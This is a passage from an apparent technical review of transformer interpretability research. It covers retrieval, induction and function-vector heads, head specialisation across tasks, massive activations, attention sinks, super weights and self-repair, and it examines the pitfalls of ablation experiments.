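The method selects heads that push towards the correct answer, so disabling them might make that answer less likely whatever their function. Gema and colleagues tried to rule this out by disabling the 50 heads with the most negative scores, and performance hardly changed. They describe these heads as also pushing strongly towards the answer, but mainly from the haystack.

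I don't think this control works as intended, because the formula makes such heads unlikely to rank at the bottom. With a 12-token needle in 3,000 tokens, the formula multiplies the haystack's contribution by about 0.004. To score −4 through the haystack alone, a head would need a total contribution there of about 1,000, compared with 58.3 in the paper's illustration. A head can reach −4 much more easily by pushing against the answer when it reads the needle, and disabling such a head shouldn't hurt performance.

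The tests of other abilities are better evidence. With the top heads disabled, the models still matched cities to countries, answered popular trivia questions and did simple sums about as well as before. So the models don't need these heads to produce correct answers in general.

No control yet compares the top-scoring heads with random heads from the same layers. In the three Qwen3 models, the top-scoring groups of heads are all in the last quarter of the layers, while the random heads come from the whole network. The score also measures only what a head adds directly to the output, which favours late heads. Patching, which includes indirect effects, also pointed to late layers in the two models where Gema and colleagues tried it.

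### Which heads need the whole text

Finding retrieval heads can help engineers reduce a model's memory use. As a model generates text, it stores two vectors for each earlier token, a key and a value. Its attention heads use the keys to select tokens and the values to copy information from them. This store, the KV cache, grows with the text and can fill a graphics card's memory. If only a few heads use distant tokens, the others can work with a much smaller cache.

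*DuoAttention* (2024) keeps the full cache for retrieval heads. Its "streaming" heads keep only the most recent tokens and the first few tokens, which many heads attend to by default. Restricting the retrieval heads in the same way severely damaged the model's ability to find a passkey in a long text, while restricting the streaming heads had little effect.

Du, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Which Heads Matter for Reasoning?*, asked which heads need the full cache when a model writes long chains of reasoning. They gave each head an adjustable gate $\alpha$ between 0 and 1:

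$$\text{output} = \alpha \cdot \text{full attention} + (1-\alpha) \cdot \text{local attention}$$

Local attention covers only the first few and the most recent tokens. The researchers froze the model and trained only the gates, using reinforcement learning on 3,000 maths problems that the model could already solve. Correct answers earned a reward, and a penalty pushed every gate towards zero, so a gate could stay high only if its head's access to the full text helped the model answer correctly. After training, the heads with the highest gates kept the full cache and the rest kept 80 tokens each.

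This reduced the cache by 20–60%, depending on the model and task, with little loss of accuracy. We learn more about hubs from the limits than from the savings. The table shows how accurately a Llama model with 8 billion parameters answered reasoning questions about texts of 64,000 tokens. It scored 49.25% with every cache intact.

| Share of heads with a small cache | Heads chosen by DuoAttention | Heads chosen by reinforcement learning |
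|---|---|---|
| 20% | 49.5% | 50.5% |
| 40% | 48.75% | 52.5% |
| 60% | 35.25% | 45.25% |
| 80% | 1.5% | 15.0% |

When only the best fifth of the heads kept the full text, the model lost more than two-thirds of its accuracy. Reasoning over a long text therefore seems to need far more than the 3–6% of heads that pass the copying threshold. The comparison exaggerates the difference somewhat, because heads in these models share caches in groups of four or more, and if one head needs the full cache, its whole group must keep it. The other heads' caches were also very small. With 80% of the heads using small caches, enlarging those caches from 80 to 320 tokens raised accuracy on a set of maths problems from 40.6% to 64.6%.

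Restricting the reasoning heads also makes the model fail differently from restricting the retrieval heads. When Du and colleagues restricted the retrieval heads selected with DuoAttention, the model usually stayed fluent but ran out of space before reaching an answer. When they restricted the reasoning heads, it repeated itself or gave wrong answers. In two of the three models, restricting the reasoning heads also reduced accuracy much more sharply. In the third, Qwen-3-4B-Thinking, accuracy was about equally sensitive to restricting either set.

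### Models with only a few attention layers

State-space models replace attention with a running summary. The summary has a fixed size, so these models run efficiently but lose exact details. Hybrid models combine state-space layers with a few attention layers, so researchers can use them to study what attention does when information can also move between positions through the state-space layers.

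*Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval* (Michalak and Abreu, 2025) tested three hybrids: two sizes of RecurrentGemma, and Jamba, which has attention in one layer out of eight. With all attention switched off, the models could no longer find the needle. Repeating the text and the question didn't help. Michalak's thesis on the same experiments, *Exploring Retrieval in Hybrid SSM-Transformers*, reports a score of about 3% for Jamba and zero for the other two.

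Other abilities depended less on attention. Without it, Jamba lost 6.6 points on GLUE, a set of basic language tasks, but about 42 points on MMLU, a harder knowledge test, which left it close to chance. The MMLU prompts included five worked examples and a list of possible answers, so the model had more to look up in the prompt than in a test of recall alone.

Michalak and Abreu also kept only five of the 32 heads in each of Jamba's attention layers, about 15%, and report near-perfect retrieval. The thesis reports losses of 16.4% on retrieval and 7.4% on MMLU in the same setting. The paper's abstract says the reduced model kept 84% of its MMLU performance, but by the thesis figures that number matches retrieval, and MMLU kept about 93%. More importantly for the search for a hub, the method kept whichever five heads in each layer had the most concentrated attention at the time. The experiment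 therefore shows that a few heads are enough at any moment, but not that the same few are enough throughout. All the tests also used the same needle.

Bick and colleagues did use a fixed set of heads. They switched off the heads of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model one at a time and measured how well the model could still look up values in an artificial list. They kept the most important heads, replaced the others with state-space components, and trained the resulting model to imitate the original.

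With no attention heads, the new model scored 13.2% on the artificial lookup task. With 10 of the original 512, it scored 99.0%. Its accuracy at extracting facts from web pages rose from 27.7% to 71.1%, compared with 78.6% for the original model. Across five tasks that rely on the context, the new model reached 95% of the original's average score with 10 heads, up from 49% with none. Those five include the lookup task, which inflates the gain because it was also used to select the heads. Without it, the new model reached about 93% with 10 heads and about 66% with none. A Qwen model gave similar results.

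This result is the strongest evidence for a small set, since 10 heads are only 2% of the total. But retraining may have moved work into those 10 heads or trained the new components to do what the other 502 heads had done. The result shows that a retrained model can work with only 10 attention heads, but the original Llama may have depended on more.

Removing all the attention heads slightly raised the model's scores on tasks that rely mostly on stored knowledge. The model still had to process the questions, so the state-space components were evidently moving enough information between positions for that.

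### A gateway or one operation

Not all contextual information passes through retrieval heads. The models that Gema and colleagues tested could still do simple sums with their top retrieval heads disabled. To answer "What is 47 + 23?", a transformer has to bring both numbers to the position where it writes the answer, and only attention can do that. Other heads can therefore handle a short question, but retrieval heads matter when the model has to find a particular item among thousands of tokens.

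Even for long texts, there may not be one set of retrieval heads. *MuDAF* (2025) selected the 50 heads of Llama-3.1-8B that were best at picking out the relevant passage among several documents. Switching them off severely damaged performance on LongBench, a collection of long-text tasks, while switching off heads chosen with the needle test or at random did less damage. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) notes that heads chosen for copying transfer poorly between subject areas.

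Direct comparisons of the lists support the same conclusion. In the table, "reranking heads" are those that *Contrastive Retrieval Heads for Improved Attention-Based Reranking* (2025) selected because they separate relevant documents from irrelevant ones. "Contextual heads" come from *Focus Directions Make Your Language Models Pay More Attention to Relevant Contexts* (2025), which describes them as controlling the model's overall attention.

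| Lists compared | Model | Heads in common |
|---|---|---|
| Needle heads and reranking heads | Llama-3.1-8B | 0 of 8 |
| Needle heads and reranking heads | Mistral-7B | 2 of 8 |
| Query-focused heads and reranking heads | Llama-3.1-8B | 3 of 8 |
| Query-focused heads and reranking heads | Mistral-7B | 2 of 8 |
| Needle heads and contextual heads | Llama-3.2-3B | 5 of 20 |
| Logit-Contribution Scoring and patching | Qwen3-8B | 2 of 10 |
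| Logit-Contribution Scoring and patching | Gemma-3-12B | 3 of 10 |

Most of these overlaps are far above chance. Two random lists of eight from 1,000 heads would share one head only about 6% of the time. But the overlaps are too small for the lists to describe a single set of heads. The last two rows are the hardest to explain, because both methods were applied to the same benchmark to find the same thing. Patching tests one head at a time and can miss heads that substitute for each other, which may explain part of the disagreement. Gema and colleagues accordingly treat their top heads as important as a group, without claiming that each one is essential.

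Shorter lists also exaggerate disagreement, since a head that ranks seventh by one method and twelfth by another appears in only one of the two top-eight lists. Comparing the damage from removing each method's top 50 heads would be more informative. Researchers have done this on NoLiMa and LongBench, and the choice of method still made a large difference.

Both ways of scoring retrieval heads are based on the last step, when the model writes the answer. The copying score requires a match with the token the model is writing, and Logit-Contribution Scoring counts only a head's direct effect on that token. A head that supplied a fact to many components in the middle layers could score poorly on both. To find out whether retrieval heads also supply other parts of the model, researchers would have to change what one head delivers and trace the effect through each later component separately.

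## Induction and function-vector heads: carrying the task

Retrieval heads supply a fact from the text, but some prompts also require the model to infer the task. Given "hot: cold, tall: short, early:", a language model will usually answer "late", although the prompt never mentions opposites. Researchers call this in-context learning, or few-shot learning when the prompt contains a few worked examples, and it doesn't change the model's weights. Only attention moves information between positions, so some heads must bring the task, or clues to it, to the last position, where the model produces its answer. If the same few heads did this for every task, they would be good candidates for a hub.

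### Induction heads

An early explanation of in-context learning was the induction head, which continues a pattern that has already appeared in the text. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, describe how it works together with a head in an earlier layer. Take the text "The cat sat on the mat. The cat":

1. The earlier head copies information about each token to the position after it. The position of "sat" now also records that "cat" came before it.
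2. At the second "cat", the induction head searches for a position with that record. It finds "sat", attends to it and copies it, which makes "sat" more likely as the next word.

The same rule works for any tokens, so researchers test for induction heads by giving the model a random sequence that repeats. A head qualifies if, during the repeat, it attends to the token that followed the current one the first time and raises that token's score. This is relay, because the head passes on a token without combining it with anything.

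Olsson and colleagues suspected that induction heads were responsible for most in-context learning, which they measured as how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Early in training, between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, this advantage rose from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4, and induction heads formed in the same period. Neither change happened in one-layer models, which can't pair heads from different layers. They then altered the architecture so that each position's key could include part of the previous position's key. This made the head in the earlier layer unnecessary, and in-context learning appeared in one-layer models too.

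Removing the induction heads from small models without MLP layers eliminated almost all of the advantage. Olsson and colleagues did not run ablations on their large models and described the evidence from those models as correlational.

Later work supports a narrower claim. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that batch size and context length predict when induction heads form, regardless of model size. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters learned to predict artificial token sequences. Removing all their induction heads reduced their performance to chance, while removing the same number of other heads made little difference. A 3-billion-parameter model did badly without its induction heads but still beat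 chance.

Models need induction heads to continue repeated sequences. But "late" doesn't appear in the prompt about opposites, so literal copying can't produce it. Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads also match patterns that are similar but not identical. Alternatively, other heads may carry a description of the task.

### Function vectors

In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) searched for heads of this second kind. Most of their detailed results come from GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model with 448 heads.

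For each task $t$, they ran the model on many prompts with correct examples and averaged each head's output at the last position:

$$\bar{a}_h^{\,t} = \frac{1}{|P_t|} \sum_{p \in P_t} a_h(p)$$

Here $P_t$ is the set of prompts and $a_h(p)$ is the output of head $h$ on prompt $p$. The prompts use different words but share the same task, so the average mostly keeps what relates to the task.

Next, they shuffled the answers in the examples, giving prompts like "hot: short, tall: cold, early:", which no longer demonstrate a consistent task. They replaced one head's output with its average from the correct prompts and measured how much the probability of the right answer $y$ rose:

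$$\text{effect}(h) = f(\tilde{p} \mid a_h := \bar{a}_h^{\,t})[y] - f(\tilde{p})[y]$$

Here $\tilde{p}$ is the shuffled prompt and $f(\cdot)[y]$ is the probability that the model gives to $y$. If the model gives "late" a probability of 0.05 on the shuffled prompt and 0.35 after the replacement, the head's effect is 0.30. Todd and colleagues averaged each head's effect over many prompts and tasks and selected the heads with the highest averages.

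They took 10 heads in GPT-J, 20 in the smallest Llama 2 model and 100 in the largest, or about 2% of each model's heads. A task's *function vector* is the sum of these heads' average outputs on that task. The selection doesn't seem to depend much on the prompts. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) used a different method that needs no shuffled prompts, and found 7 to 10 of the same ten heads when it changed the prompts.

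Todd and colleagues tested whether the vector is sufficient by adding it to the residual stream at the last position of each new prompt, about a third of the way through the layers. Some prompts had shuffled examples, and others had no examples, only a word such as "early". The table gives average accuracy over six tasks, including opposites, capital cities and translation into French.

| Model | No examples | No examples, vector added | Shuffled examples | Shuffled examples, vector added |
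|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 5.5% | 57.5% | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| GPT-NeoX | 6.7% | 57.1% | 32.5% | 90.7% |
| Llama 2 70B | 8.2% | 83.8% | 52.3% | 96.5% |

These figures cover only questions that the model answers correctly with ten good examples, so they show how much of its usual ability the vector restores. In GPT-J, adding the average of the whole residual stream at one layer, instead of the output of the ten heads, raised accuracy without examples to only 9.5%. The vector also worked in ordinary sentences. After "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means", GPT-J gave the opposite of the word 0.3% of the time without the vector for opposites and 67.7% with it.

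This is recombination, because the vector is the same whether the word is "hot" or "early", and later layers must combine it with the word to reach the right answer. Its effect fell sharply when the researchers added it in late layers, which fits this account. Here one question is applied to many words, the reverse of the experiments with France in Claude, which showed one concept being used to answer many questions.

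But the test doesn't show that the model depends on these ten heads, because the researchers inserted the vector and the same information might normally arrive by other routes too. The selection also favours heads that help with many tasks. A head with an effect of 0.30 on one task and none on 39 others would average 0.0075, so it probably wouldn't be selected even if that one task depended on it.

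Even the selected heads don't all do the same job. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) divides them into "writers", which support the correct answer, and "cancellers", which oppose it. One head opposed the correct answer on two tasks that involved applying a rule, but supported it on the opposites task, where zeroing the head lowered the correct answer's score. Zeroing it had little effect on the capital-cities task.

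### Which heads few-shot learning depends on

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 families, with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They gave every head an induction score and a function-vector score, and treated the top 2% on each score as the main heads of that kind. The two groups shared no heads in seven models and overlapped by 5–15% in the other five.

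The scores were correlated. In most models, a typical function-vector head had a higher induction score than 90–95% of all heads, and the reverse was also true. Removing many induction heads therefore also removes heads that help carry the task. To separate the two effects, Yin and Steinhardt kept the top 2% of function-vector heads when they removed induction heads, and vice versa.

The study removed between 1% and 20% of the heads by mean ablation, replacing each head's output with its average over all the tasks, and compared the results with those from removing random heads. It selected function-vector heads using 26 tasks and measured accuracy on 19 others, with ten examples in each prompt.

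| Heads removed | Few-shot accuracy | Advantage from a longer text (500th token against 50th) |
|---|---|---|
| Function-vector heads, sparing top induction heads | Falls substantially | Usually less affected |
| Induction heads, sparing top function-vector heads | Falls about as much as with random heads in models above 1 billion parameters | More affected in models above 345 million parameters, though the gap narrows with size |

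This explains much of the disagreement with the earlier work. Olsson and colleagues measured how much a longer text helps, and induction heads matter more for that measure. They also ran ablations only on small models. In Yin and Steinhardt's smallest model, induction heads and function-vector heads mattered about equally for few-shot accuracy.

The comparison somewhat favours function-vector heads, because Yin and Steinhardt selected them for their effect on few-shot answers but selected induction heads for where they attend in random sequences. Testing on new tasks reduces this advantage but doesn't remove it, because the new tasks also consist of lists of examples. An appendix adds a control with random heads from one layer at a time. This is stricter than drawing heads from the whole network, but it still doesn't match the several layers that function-vector heads occupy.

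*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) repeated the experiment on three models with 3 billion parameters: a standard one, one that gained layers during training, and one that runs some of its layers twice. In all three, function-vector heads mattered more for few-shot tasks than induction heads. But removing larger shares of the induction heads reduced few-shot performance more in the other two models than in the standard one.

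They also removed 9% of the heads and measured the damage across texts of 4,096 tokens. Damage from losing function-vector heads soon levelled off, while damage from losing induction heads kept growing and eventually became larger in the two unusual models. So which heads matter most depends on the architecture and the length of the text, as well as the task.

### From induction to function vectors during training

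Yin and Steinhardt also followed the heads of seven Pythia models through training. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads started with high induction scores, which fell as their function-vector scores rose, but no head changed in the other direction.

The preferred explanation is that the model learns induction, a simple copying mechanism, early in training, and that this helps some of the same heads later develop the more useful function-vector mechanism. This doesn't explain the function-vector heads that never had high induction scores.

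Alternatively, these heads may do both jobs throughout, and their induction scores may fall only because their attention becomes more varied. Yin and Steinhardt consider this less likely, because removing function-vector heads without high induction scores still greatly impairs performance. They suggest removing induction heads during training to see whether function-vector heads still develop. Few-shot accuracy began to improve when the induction heads appeared, long before the function-vector heads did, so something other than function-vector heads must have supported it early on.

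### Heads for different cognitive functions

Function vectors come from prompts that contain short lists of examples, and completing such prompts is a small part of what language models do. In *Cognitive Mirrors*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for heads involved in eight functions: retrieval, knowledge recall, understanding meaning, understanding grammar, calculation, inference, logical reasoning and decision-making. They had GPT-4o break questions into subquestions and label each subquestion with one function. After human checks, they had 3,402 subquestions.

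Six models from the Llama, Qwen and Yi families then answered the subquestions. For each model, the researchers trained a classifier to identify the function from all the heads' outputs. They ranked the heads by how much they contributed to the classifier's decision and cut off each list where the scores levelled out.

The number of heads on the lists varied by function and by model. Llama-3.1-8B had 59 heads for calculation and 142 for logical reasoning, out of 1,024. Retrieval heads were mostly in the middle layers, and calculation heads were more common in later ones. Ma and colleagues describe the pattern as sparse, but the eight lists for Llama-3.1-8B contain 828 entries, which would be 81% of its heads if no head appeared on more than one list.

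Suppressing the heads on a function's list usually changed the model's answers much more than suppressing the same number of random heads. The difference was less clear for calculation, and in Llama-3.2-3B suppressing random heads did more damage than suppressing the calculation heads. The researchers also suppressed the heads for one function while testing another. The table shows the percentage of answers that stayed close to the original, not the percentage that were correct.

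| Heads suppressed | Llama-3.1-8B, retrieval | Llama-3.1-8B, recall | Qwen3-8B, retrieval | Qwen3-8B, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 84.7% | 83.8% | 75.3% | 53.5% |
| Retrieval | 8.2% | 33.3% | 38.2% | 57.6% |
| Recall | 75.3% | 38.4% | 71.2% | 30.3% |

In Qwen, each group of heads matters mainly for its own function. The separation is less clean in Llama. Its recall heads had little effect on retrieval, but suppressing its retrieval heads changed slightly more of the recall answers than suppressing its recall heads did. The recall heads did have the larger effect on recall when measured by graded similarity. Even so, Llama's retrieval heads evidently do something that recall also depends on, which may be as basic as reading the question.

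In another test, Ma and colleagues suppressed Llama's retrieval heads while it worked through whole chains of subquestions. The percentage fell to zero for all four of the more complex functions. Each subquestion came with the answers to earlier ones, so a retrieval mistake could spread through the prompt even if the retrieval heads supplied nothing directly to the heads that calculate or infer. The drop therefore doesn't establish that the retrieval heads act as a hub.

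### One hub or many specialised sets

How heads are selected can largely determine whether they look shared across tasks. Averaging effects over tasks, as Todd and colleagues did, favours heads that many tasks use. Ma and colleagues' classifier favours heads that behave differently for different functions, because a head that does the same thing for every function does not help identify the one in use. *CASS* (2026) found little overlap between the top 20% of heads for different tasks, apart from a moderate overlap between coding and mathematics. But it ranked each head by how far its contribution to a task exceeded its own average, so a head that contributed equally to every task would score zero.

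It is more informative to remove the heads selected for one task and test the others. Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, did this in Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They zeroed many random subsets of heads, measured the model's accuracy each time, and used regression to estimate each head's contribution:

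$$y = \beta_0 + \Phi x + \varepsilon$$

Each entry of $y$ is the accuracy with one subset removed, the matching row of $\Phi$ records which heads were in that subset, and $x$ contains the estimated effect of removing each head. $\beta_0$ is the accuracy of the intact model, and $\varepsilon$ is the remaining error. The regression assumes that few heads matter and that their effects roughly add up. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) warns that heads often don't act independently.

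Bair and colleagues found that zeroing five heads reduced performance on the target task by up to 60%, while mostly having little effect on unrelated tasks. For example, removing the top five heads for mathematics did relatively little damage to other abilities. This is evidence for many specialised sets of heads. But they also found a few "universal heads" whose removal severely damaged many tasks at once. These look more like a hub, but zero ablation can't show whether they carry any information.

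In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) found much less specialisation when they included whole MLP layers as well as heads. They identified the most important components for six tasks in five models. Disabling a task's own components lowered its accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than disabling those of another task. With a second method of identifying components, the difference was 5.4 points.

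Li and Subramani measured overlap as the number of components on both lists divided by the number on at least one. With the first method, the lists for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56 on average. The two methods' lists for the same task overlapped by only 0.23, so the choice of method affected the list more than the choice of task.

In Llama-3.2-3B, the components shared across tasks were mostly MLP layers, along with a few general-purpose attention heads. MLP layers can't move information between positions, and they are so large that even a few of them make up much of the network.

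For attention heads alone, the evidence suggests specialised sets with a small shared part:

- *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (2026) identified the heads that matter most when models reproduce memorised text. The heads for different subject areas overlapped little, and less in larger models. But about 1.4% of the heads in the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 models mattered in every area.
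- In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026), an average of 73% of the heads identified for a task were the same whether the prompt gave instructions or examples. Similar tasks also shared many heads, while unrelated tasks often used different ones.
- *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) studied the tendency of models to reuse words from the prompt. Searches based on different relations between words returned different heads, but the selected sets had a common component that also worked for other kinds of relation. Comparing lists alone would have exaggerated the separation.

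The shared heads are the better place to look for a hub, but the evidence about them is incomplete. Function vectors carry content that changes with the task, and later layers combine it with the input word. However, researchers have tested them mainly on short word tasks. Universal heads affect a wider range of abilities, but what they carry, if anything, is unknown. Researchers could find out by patching these heads' outputs from one prompt into another.

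## When removing a component gives the wrong answer

Most of the evidence about special heads comes from removing them and seeing what the model can no longer do. But removing a component can wreck a model even if that component carries no information about the text. When a component does carry information, removing it may change almost nothing because other components make up for the loss. A search for a hub that uses this method could therefore pick out the wrong components and miss the right ones.

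### Four numbers that ruin a model

When LLaMA2-7B, an open model from Meta, processes a short sentence, its residual stream contains about 40,000 numbers at each layer. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* that up to four of these numbers are far larger than the rest, with the largest around 2,000 and a typical one about 0.2. These massive activations occur in two fixed dimensions, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. They appear abruptly in layer 2 and stay nearly constant until layer 30. Many other models have them. In Gemma 3 they can exceed 65,536, which is too large for a common 16-bit number format (*A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, 2025).

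Sun, Chen and colleagues overwrote these few values at the layer where they first appear, either with zero or with each value's average over 100 texts. The table shows the effect on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, and on average accuracy over five sets of questions.

| Model | Massive activations | Perplexity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | Unchanged | 5.47 | 68.95% |
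| LLaMA2-7B | Set to zero | Infinite | 36.75% |
| LLaMA2-7B | Set to their averages | 5.47 | 68.94% |
| LLaMA2-13B | Unchanged | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| LLaMA2-13B | Set to zero | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| LLaMA2-13B | Set to their averages | 4.88 | 71.92% |

The model works just as well when averages replace its massive activations. These averages are the same for every text, so they contain no information about the particular text being processed. The model was therefore using the massive activations as constants. The largest value in LLaMA2-7B does vary, with a standard deviation of 141, which is huge compared with an ordinary activation. That variation could have carried information, but the model evidently doesn't need it.

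As a control, the researchers zeroed the same number of typical-sized activations, which did no harm. This control matches the number of values zeroed but not the size of the change. Zeroing a value of 0.2 barely changes the residual stream, while zeroing a value of 2,000 changes it a lot.

### Why zero and mean ablation disagree

Suppose a model must answer "Paris" for texts about France and "Madrid" for texts about Spain. A late layer adds up its inputs, subtracts 100, and answers "Paris" if the result is positive and "Madrid" if it is negative. In one version of the model, the component we remove always writes 100, and another component writes +1 for France or −1 for Spain. In the other version, the component we remove carries the information about the country itself, writing 101 for France and 99 for Spain.

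| What the removed component writes | Result when intact (France, Spain) | After zero ablation | After mean ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 100 | +1, −1 | −99, −101 | +1, −1 |
| 101 or 99 | +1, −1 | −100, −100 | 0, 0 |

With zero ablation, both versions of the model answer "Madrid" every time, so the test can't distinguish a component that supplies a constant from one that carries information. Mean ablation leaves the first version working perfectly but removes the information the second needs to answer.

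The average has to come from the right position, though. If a 128-token text has a value of 2,500 at the first token and values near zero elsewhere, the average over all positions is only about 20. Replacing 2,500 with 20 would remove the constant almost as thoroughly as replacing it with zero. Sun, Chen and colleagues avoided this by averaging each massive activation separately.

### Constants and attention sinks

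In a real model, the damage depends on a rescaling step. Before a layer in a Llama-style model reads the residual stream, it rescales the vector at each position to a fixed length:

$$\text{norm}(h) = \sqrt{d}\,\frac{h}{\lVert h \rVert}$$

For example, a vector might have $d = 4{,}096$ dimensions, with two values of 2,500 and −1,500 and the rest about 0.2. Rescaling turns the two large values into about 55 and −33, and the others into about 0.004. This almost erases the position's ordinary content, so later layers receive nearly the same vector there whatever the text. If a researcher zeroes the two large values before rescaling, the others become about 1.0, more than 200 times larger than without the change. Later layers then receive a vector quite unlike the usual one at that position.

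*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traced how models use this constant vector. A head's attention weights must add up to 1, so even when a head needs nothing from earlier text, the weight has to go somewhere. Many heads then attend mostly to the first token, which researchers call an attention sink. Heads can detect this token easily because its vector is nearly constant.

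An attention sink at the first token can't contain anything about the text that follows, because that token can attend only to itself. It still looks like a hub on a diagram of where heads attend, since many heads attend to it. What the position does contain hardly depends on which token is there. In seven Llama and Qwen models, more than 98% of vocabulary tokens produced massive activations when they came first. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) notes that sinks persist even in sequences of random tokens.

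Sinks at punctuation marks are less clear-cut. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) points out that these positions often gather information from the words before them, so a head that attends to a full stop may be collecting a summary of the sentence.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues also trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch with various design changes. The sink ratio in the table is roughly the share of heads that concentrate attention on the first token.

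| Change | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra rescaling after each block | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| A gate that can turn each head down, depending on the text | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| Training only on predictions from the 1,024th token onwards | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

Extra rescaling shrank the massive activations but left the sinks in place. Training only on later positions reduced the sinks, while the largest activation grew tenfold. The two phenomena usually occur together, but each can occur without the other, and none of these changes made the models worse at predicting text. A language model can therefore do without them if it learns that way from the start, but a model that already relies on massive activations collapses when they are set to zero.

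The gate removed most of the sinks, which suggests that attending to a sink switches off a head when it has nothing to contribute. The vector at the sink is constant, but how much attention a head gives it depends on the text.

*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that eliminating sinks lowers performance, while moderately weakening them improves it. This is compatible with the results above if the harm comes from removing an off switch without replacing it.

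Losing attention sinks doesn't fully explain why removing massive activations is so harmful. In *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning*, Li (2026) overwrote the three dimensions with the largest activations throughout three models. In Llama-3-8B, the share of attention on the first token fell from 67.5% to 4.9%. In GPT-2 and Pythia-410m, the sinks remained. Yet the loss rose by at least 4.5 nats in all three models, compared with at most 0.18 when Li overwrote random dimensions. The test used only eight texts, but effects this large are unlikely to be noise.

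### Super weights

A single weight can be the source of these constants. Yu and colleagues traced massive activations to individual entries, which they called super weights, in the output matrices of MLP layers. Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) retested this finding in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*.

Zeroing the super weights that Yu and colleagues listed for OLMo-7B raised its perplexity from 9.59 to 42,024. OLMo-1B, Phi-3-mini, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B also collapsed under the same test. In OLMo-1B, the same nine weights produced the largest activation spikes in all 1,000 texts.

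The measured damage depended heavily on the metric. OLMo-7B's perplexity rose more than 4,000-fold, but its accuracy on four-choice science questions fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%. A model that has almost lost the ability to predict text can still often rank the right answer above three wrong ones, so a multiple-choice test can understate serious damage.

Subramanian and colleagues also zeroed the largest weights in five other models, with no measurable effect. They conclude that the collapse doesn't occur in every language model, but the experiment supports only the narrower claim that a large weight isn't necessarily a super weight. Those five models might have super weights that a search by size doesn't find.

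A weight's importance was also a poor guide to whether training it would help. When the researchers trained only the weights they had selected as super weights in OLMo-1B, accuracy on the science questions fell from about 61% to roughly 25%, which is chance level. Training 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the same matrices raised accuracy to 64%. However, the researchers selected these super weights by size, a method that had failed to find important weights in the other five models.

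In *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) report that an even narrower control point, a single number in the input to one MLP layer, determines whether massive activations appear. The number's position in the input is fixed for each model. When the number passes a threshold, the layer outputs a mix of a few columns of its output matrix that already have the shape of a massive activation.

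Super weights are single numbers among billions, yet the model collapses without them. Judged only by the damage from removing so small a part, they would rank above every attention head as hubs. But a weight is the same for every text, and the massive activations it helps produce serve as constants, so the collapse doesn't show that either one carries information about the text. Bair and colleagues identified their universal heads by zeroing them, so those heads might also serve as constants.

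### Self-repair

The opposite error occurs when a component has a role but removing it does little damage. The first known example came from GPT-2 small, on the sentences about Mary and John also used to measure synergy. Heads called name movers attend to "Mary", the correct answer, and copy it to the end of the sentence. If a researcher removes them, heads in later layers change their output and partly restore the answer, an effect called self-repair.

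These invented numbers show how it hides a head's contribution. Each row gives how much some heads favour "Mary" over "John".

| Heads | Intact | Name movers removed |
|---|---|---|
| Name movers | +3.0 | 0 |
| Suppression heads | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| Backup heads | 0 | +1.0 |
| Everything else | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Total | +2.0 | +1.0 |

The name movers contributed 3.0, but removing them lowers the total by only 1.0. Self-repair offsets the other 2.0, with 1.0 coming from suppression heads and 1.0 from backup heads.

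Suppression heads normally lower the score of a word that the model is about to repeat. When the name movers are removed, "Mary" is a weaker candidate, so these heads suppress it less. *Copy Suppression* (2023) found that two heads of this type account for 39% of the self-repair in GPT-2 small. Backup heads instead start to supply the name themselves, which makes them a second route for the same information.

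For a study of hubs, this difference matters more than the total. When a suppression head suppresses less, it offsets some of the lost performance without delivering the name by another route. So a small drop in performance doesn't always mean that the information had a second path through the network, and in this task much of the repair doesn't involve one.

*Copy Suppression* cites work by McGrath and colleagues on the same effect in larger models. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured it on ordinary text, using Pythia-1B and a million tokens. The researchers replaced each head's output with its output from a different text and compared two quantities:

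$$\text{self-repair} = \text{direct effect lost} - \text{drop in the correct token's score}$$

To focus on cases where a head was doing something, one study averaged over the 2% of tokens where that head had its largest direct effect. Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, but it was incomplete, so removing one of these heads still caused a small but noticeable drop.

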